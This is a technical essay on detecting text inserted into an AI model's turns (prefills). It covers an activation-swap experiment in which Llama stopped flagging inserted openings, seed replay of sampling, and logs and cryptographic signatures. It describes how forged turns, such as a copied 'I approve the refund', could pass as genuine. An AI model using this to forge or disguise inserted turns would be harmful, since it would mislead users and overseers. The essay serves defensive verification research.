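The reverse swap stopped Llama from detecting real prefills. G. and Lindsey inserted an opening about haggis after the open request, and Llama flagged it. They then replaced the stored information with that from "Describe haggis". They tested the five areas in which short prefills reliably triggered detection. Before the swap, Llama gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterwards, the probability was 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four areas.

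The intervention described earlier worked without the surprisal and entropy representations, so Llama seems to compare the topic of its answer with a stored topic instead. The evidence comes from one model and a few simple requests.

### Why a plan doesn't rescue an unlikely draw

A model's memory of its plan does not help it tell its own unlikely words from someone else's. The network forms the plan from its weights and the earlier text before the sampler draws the next token, so the plan is the same whether the sampler then draws "wrong" or a person types it. If the model was about to write "You're absolutely right", "wrong" conflicts with the plan equally in both cases.

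Neither paper tested words that a model sampled contrary to its own plan, so this is an inference from how the network works. The swapped-plan experiment supports it, since a mismatch was enough to make Llama disown an answer it had written freely.

The false-positive rate depends on how often the sampler departs from the model's plan. Suppose a model plans to name pizza as its food, but the sampler picks something else in one reply out of 20. A test that attributes every departure from the plan to someone else then has a false-positive rate of 5% on that request. The rate would be lower if the plan included several foods.

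Comparing a reply's topic with the model's planned topic may help identify authorship when only the wording is unlikely. If a model nearly always opens with "Okay" and the sampler draws "Alright", the surprisal is high, but the topic hasn't changed. A topic comparison would accept this reply, which a strict surprisal test might reject. But it would also accept inserted text on the planned topic, as Llama did after the reverse swap.

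A plan written in the model's reasoning is different, because the sampler drew those words too. If the reasoning ends with a decision to answer "scarf", any scorer with that reasoning in its context will assign "scarf" a high probability.

### Replaying the draw

A checker needs information about the draw itself to tell a chance draw from an insertion. Sampling software usually gets its random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so anyone who has the seed can repeat the draw.

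Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a check of this kind for Gumbel-max sampling, the method in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. The sampler first removes any tokens that its truncation rules exclude. It then gives every remaining token v a random noise value g(v) and selects the token with the largest value of

u(v) + T × g(v)

As before, u(v) is the token's raw score and T is the temperature. To make each noise value, the software draws a random number R between 0 and 1 and computes

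g = −ln(−ln R)

With noise of this shape, each token is chosen with exactly the probability given by the ordinary sampling formula. At temperature 1, the log probability can replace the raw score, because the two differ by the same amount for every token. The table applies the method to the four invented candidates after "You're absolutely", using invented noise.

| Next token | Probability | Log-probability | Noise | Sum |
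|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.40 | −0.51 |
| correct | 0.07 | −2.66 | 1.10 | −1.56 |
| brilliant | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.20 | −3.71 |
| wrong | 0.01 | −4.61 | 4.90 | 0.29 |

The sampler picked "wrong" because the word happened to get a noise value that comes up about once in 135 draws. A checker with the seed can generate the same noise, add it to the same scores and get "wrong" again. This confirms that the sampler drew the word, however unlikely it was.

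Suppose instead that the sampler drew "right" and someone changed it to "wrong". The saved noise still selects "right", so the replay doesn't match the text. If someone swaps one of the hundred equally likely first names for another, the probabilities can't reveal the change, but the replay returns the original name.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a checker can get the scores at every position from one pass of the model over the finished text, without generating the reply again. The checker then repeats each draw separately, using the tokens that are actually in the text as context. If it used its own draws as context, one mismatch would lead to a different continuation, and almost every later token would fail to match.

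### Unlikely tokens become evidence of ownership

Suppose someone writes a passage without knowing the noise and passes it off as the model's reply. Their choice of words is independent of the noise, so each token matches the replay only with the probability that the sampler would have drawn it. A genuine token nearly always matches, so a match favours the model by a likelihood ratio of about 1 divided by the token's probability.

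When a token has a probability of 0.001, a match is about 1,000 times more likely if the model produced the token than if someone else inserted it. The logarithm of that ratio, 6.9 nats, equals the token's surprisal, which a surprisal test counts as evidence against the model's authorship. Even if half of all such tokens were insertions, only about one in 1,000 of the matching tokens would be an insertion.

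A match at a predictable token is very weak evidence of authorship. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.98, an inserted copy would match 98% of the time.

The evidence grows quickly with the number of tokens. If each token in a 30-token span has a probability of 0.05, an insertion would match at every position with a probability of 0.05³⁰, or about one in 10³⁹. The test should not require all 30 to match, though, because numerical differences make some genuine tokens fail. If each genuine token had an independent 2% chance of failing, that requirement would reject 45% of genuine spans.

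Suppose the tester accepts the span as genuine if at least 20 of the 30 tokens match. Even if one in ten genuine tokens failed to match, the test would wrongly reject only about one genuine span in 11,000, and fewer than one insertion in 10¹⁸ would pass. The same span has 90 nats of surprisal, so a surprisal test would probably attribute it to someone else.

These figures assume that whoever inserts the text can't choose the seed. If they could, they would need about 1,000 tries, on average, to find a seed that selects a particular token whose probability is 0.001, and about 10³⁹ tries to find one that produces the 30-token span.

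### How often a replay disowns genuine text

Karvonen and colleagues tested replay on three open models. Each model answered 2,000 prompts, with up to 512 tokens per answer, using temperature 1, nucleus sampling at 0.95 and top-k at 50. They generated the genuine text on several combinations of processors and software to create realistic rounding differences. The table shows how often the replay selected the same token as the text, and how often its truncation rules excluded a genuine token.

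| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine text: tokens that match | 99% | 99% | 95% to nearly 100% |
| Genuine text: tokens the replay excludes | 0.04–0.05% | 0.05–0.06% | 0.01–0.24% |
| Same model, wrong seed: tokens that match | 76% | 79% | 85% |
| Sampled at 1.1, replayed at 1.0: tokens that match | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Model compressed to 4 bits: tokens that match | 92% | 92% | 93% |

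The hardest insertion for a surprisal test is text that the same model wrote in a different draw, shown in the row for the wrong seed. Its mean surprisal was almost identical to that of the genuine text, at 0.27 nats for both in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The replay still distinguished the two, because only the genuine text fitted the noise. Its AUROC for Qwen3-30B-A3B was 98% with 30 tokens and above 99.9% with 100. The researchers picked these tokens at random from the whole collection, so a run of consecutive tokens from one reply might give a different result.

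A small temperature error also affects the replay less than it affects surprisal, since at least 97% of tokens still matched. But it raised the share of tokens that the replay excluded to between 0.4% and 0.85%.

As with other single-token tests, rejecting a whole turn after one failure doesn't work on long turns. Even if the tester counts only excluded tokens, and these appear at 0.05% of positions in genuine text, this rule would reject 39% of genuine 1,000-token turns, assuming positions are independent.

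Rinberg and colleagues report similar rates. In their experiments, numerical noise left the next token undetermined at about 2% of positions. They also scored each token by how plausible it was given the seed, and roughly 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B received the most suspicious score possible.

The base rate also matters. If 1% of genuine tokens fail the test and one token in 10,000 is inserted, a token that fails has only about a 1% chance of being an insertion.

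### Rounding errors hit unlikely tokens hardest

The average match rates hide that replay is less reliable for unlikely tokens, which matter most here. Suppose a rounding difference lowers one token's raw score by 0.1 in the replay, at temperature 1. If the token's probability was 0.001, it falls to about 0.0009. With the same noise, the replay then fails to select the token in about 9.5% of the draws that originally selected it. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the same error changes only about 1% of those draws.

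Likely tokens make up most of a chat reply and match almost regardless of the noise, which raises the average match rate. An exact-match test therefore has more false positives on unlikely tokens than that average suggests.

Karvonen and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring how far each token falls short of the winner, capping extreme values. Rounding usually makes a genuine token lose only narrowly, whereas an unlikely inserted token usually loses by a lot. A tester can therefore accept any token within d nats of the winner, which at temperature 1 multiplies an insertion's chance of passing by at most e^d. A tolerance of 0.1 nats would accept every genuine token in the example above, and would raise the chance of passing for an inserted token with probability 0.001 only to about 0.0011.

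The tolerance a tester needs depends on the model and the hardware. Excluded tokens aside, 99.9% of Llama's genuine tokens were within 0.15 nats of the winning token, and 99.99% were within about 2. With a tolerance of 2 nats, an inserted token with probability 0.001 would pass up to 0.74% of the time, so a match would still be about 135 times as likely if the model had generated the token as if someone had inserted it.

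Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, was less stable. When it wrote text on one type of processor and the checker used another, one genuine token in 1,000 fell short by more than 4 nats. A tolerance of 4 nats would reduce the factor of 1,000 to about 18.

The sampling method also affects replay. Some software, including Hugging Face's, lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a single random number and selects the token whose interval contains it. A token with probability 0.001 has an interval only 0.001 wide. In 16-bit arithmetic, the top token's probability can vary by several times that amount between runs, which can shift the whole interval away from the saved random number. A test that requires an exact replay would then reject the token even though the sampler drew it. For this method, Karvonen and colleagues propose a score that also gives credit when the saved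 number falls just outside the interval.

### What a replay needs

To replay a generation, the checker needs the model's weights, the exact tokens, the sampling code with its settings, and the seed. A company that runs its own model can have all of these. Customers can replay an open-weight model if the service lets them set the seed and tells them how the seed is used, but they can't replay a model whose weights are secret.

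At temperature zero, the checker doesn't need a seed, because the sampler always takes the top token. But that setting never produces the unlikely draws that cause false positives.

Many services also use speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test this setup, but they suggest that the server would have to record how it arrived at each token and that the checker would have to run both models.

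A model can't reconstruct its own draws by reading the conversation, because the sampler adds only the selected token to the text, not the noise. The model can't tell from the word "wrong" whether the noise for that word was 4.90 or whether there was a draw at all.

The text can still contain enough information to identify a short seed. There are about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds, and a program with the weights and sampling code could try them all. If a passage has a total surprisal of 30 nats, a wrong seed has about a one in 10¹³ chance of reproducing it, so a seed that does reproduce it is almost certainly the right one. Longer seeds make the search impractical. Even for short seeds, the search requires a program with access to the raw scores, and a model can't do it by rereading its reply.

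### Logs and signatures

A server can avoid the numerical problems by recording what it generated, most simply in a log of each reply's tokens and the conversation they belong to. If someone later asks whether the model wrote a turn, the server compares the turn with the log. This comparison doesn't use the tokens' probabilities, so an unlikely draw can't cause a false positive.

To save space, the server can store a cryptographic hash of each turn instead of a full log. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text, so the server can use it to detect that a turn has changed, but not to identify the altered words as it could with a full log.

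A server can sign each reply instead of keeping a log. It uses a secret key to compute a short code from the text, and the developer saves the code and sends it back with the conversation. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid code for different text. The signature should also cover the earlier conversation. Otherwise, someone could copy a genuine "Yes, I approve the refund" from one customer's conversation into another's, and the code would still be valid.

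Both methods can fail on genuine text. If an application reformats a tool call, the text no longer matches the log or the signature, even though the model wrote the content. Shortening a long reply has the same effect unless the server signs it in pieces. A missing record is also weak evidence of an insertion, because the log may have expired, the application may have discarded the signature, or another company's model may have written the turn. A careful system would report these cases as "unverified" rather than "not mine".

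A log can also correctly identify the source of a text when the sampler was faulty. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the sampler from choosing the most likely tokens and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. A replay with correct software would fail to reproduce many of those tokens, because its sampler could choose the likely ones. A log would show that the service had produced the text and that nobody had inserted it.

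| Evidence | What the checker needs | Who can use it | Likely verdict on an unlikely token the model drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored plan | The model's internal states | The model, or a researcher with the weights | "Not mine" if the token departs from the plan |
| Replay | Weights, exact tokens, sampling code, settings and seed | The company running the model, or a customer using an open-weight model with a known seed | "Mine", apart from numerical errors |
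| Log | A record of the original reply | The company running the server, or anyone it gives access | "Mine" if the text is unchanged |
| Signature | The signature, the signed text and a key to check it | The company, or anyone with a public checking key | "Mine" if the text is unchanged |

The model can benefit from a replay, a log or a signature only if the server passes on the result. The server could check each assistant turn before the model reads it and mark any that fail. The mark would need a form that developers and users can't write, or someone inserting text could label it as genuine.
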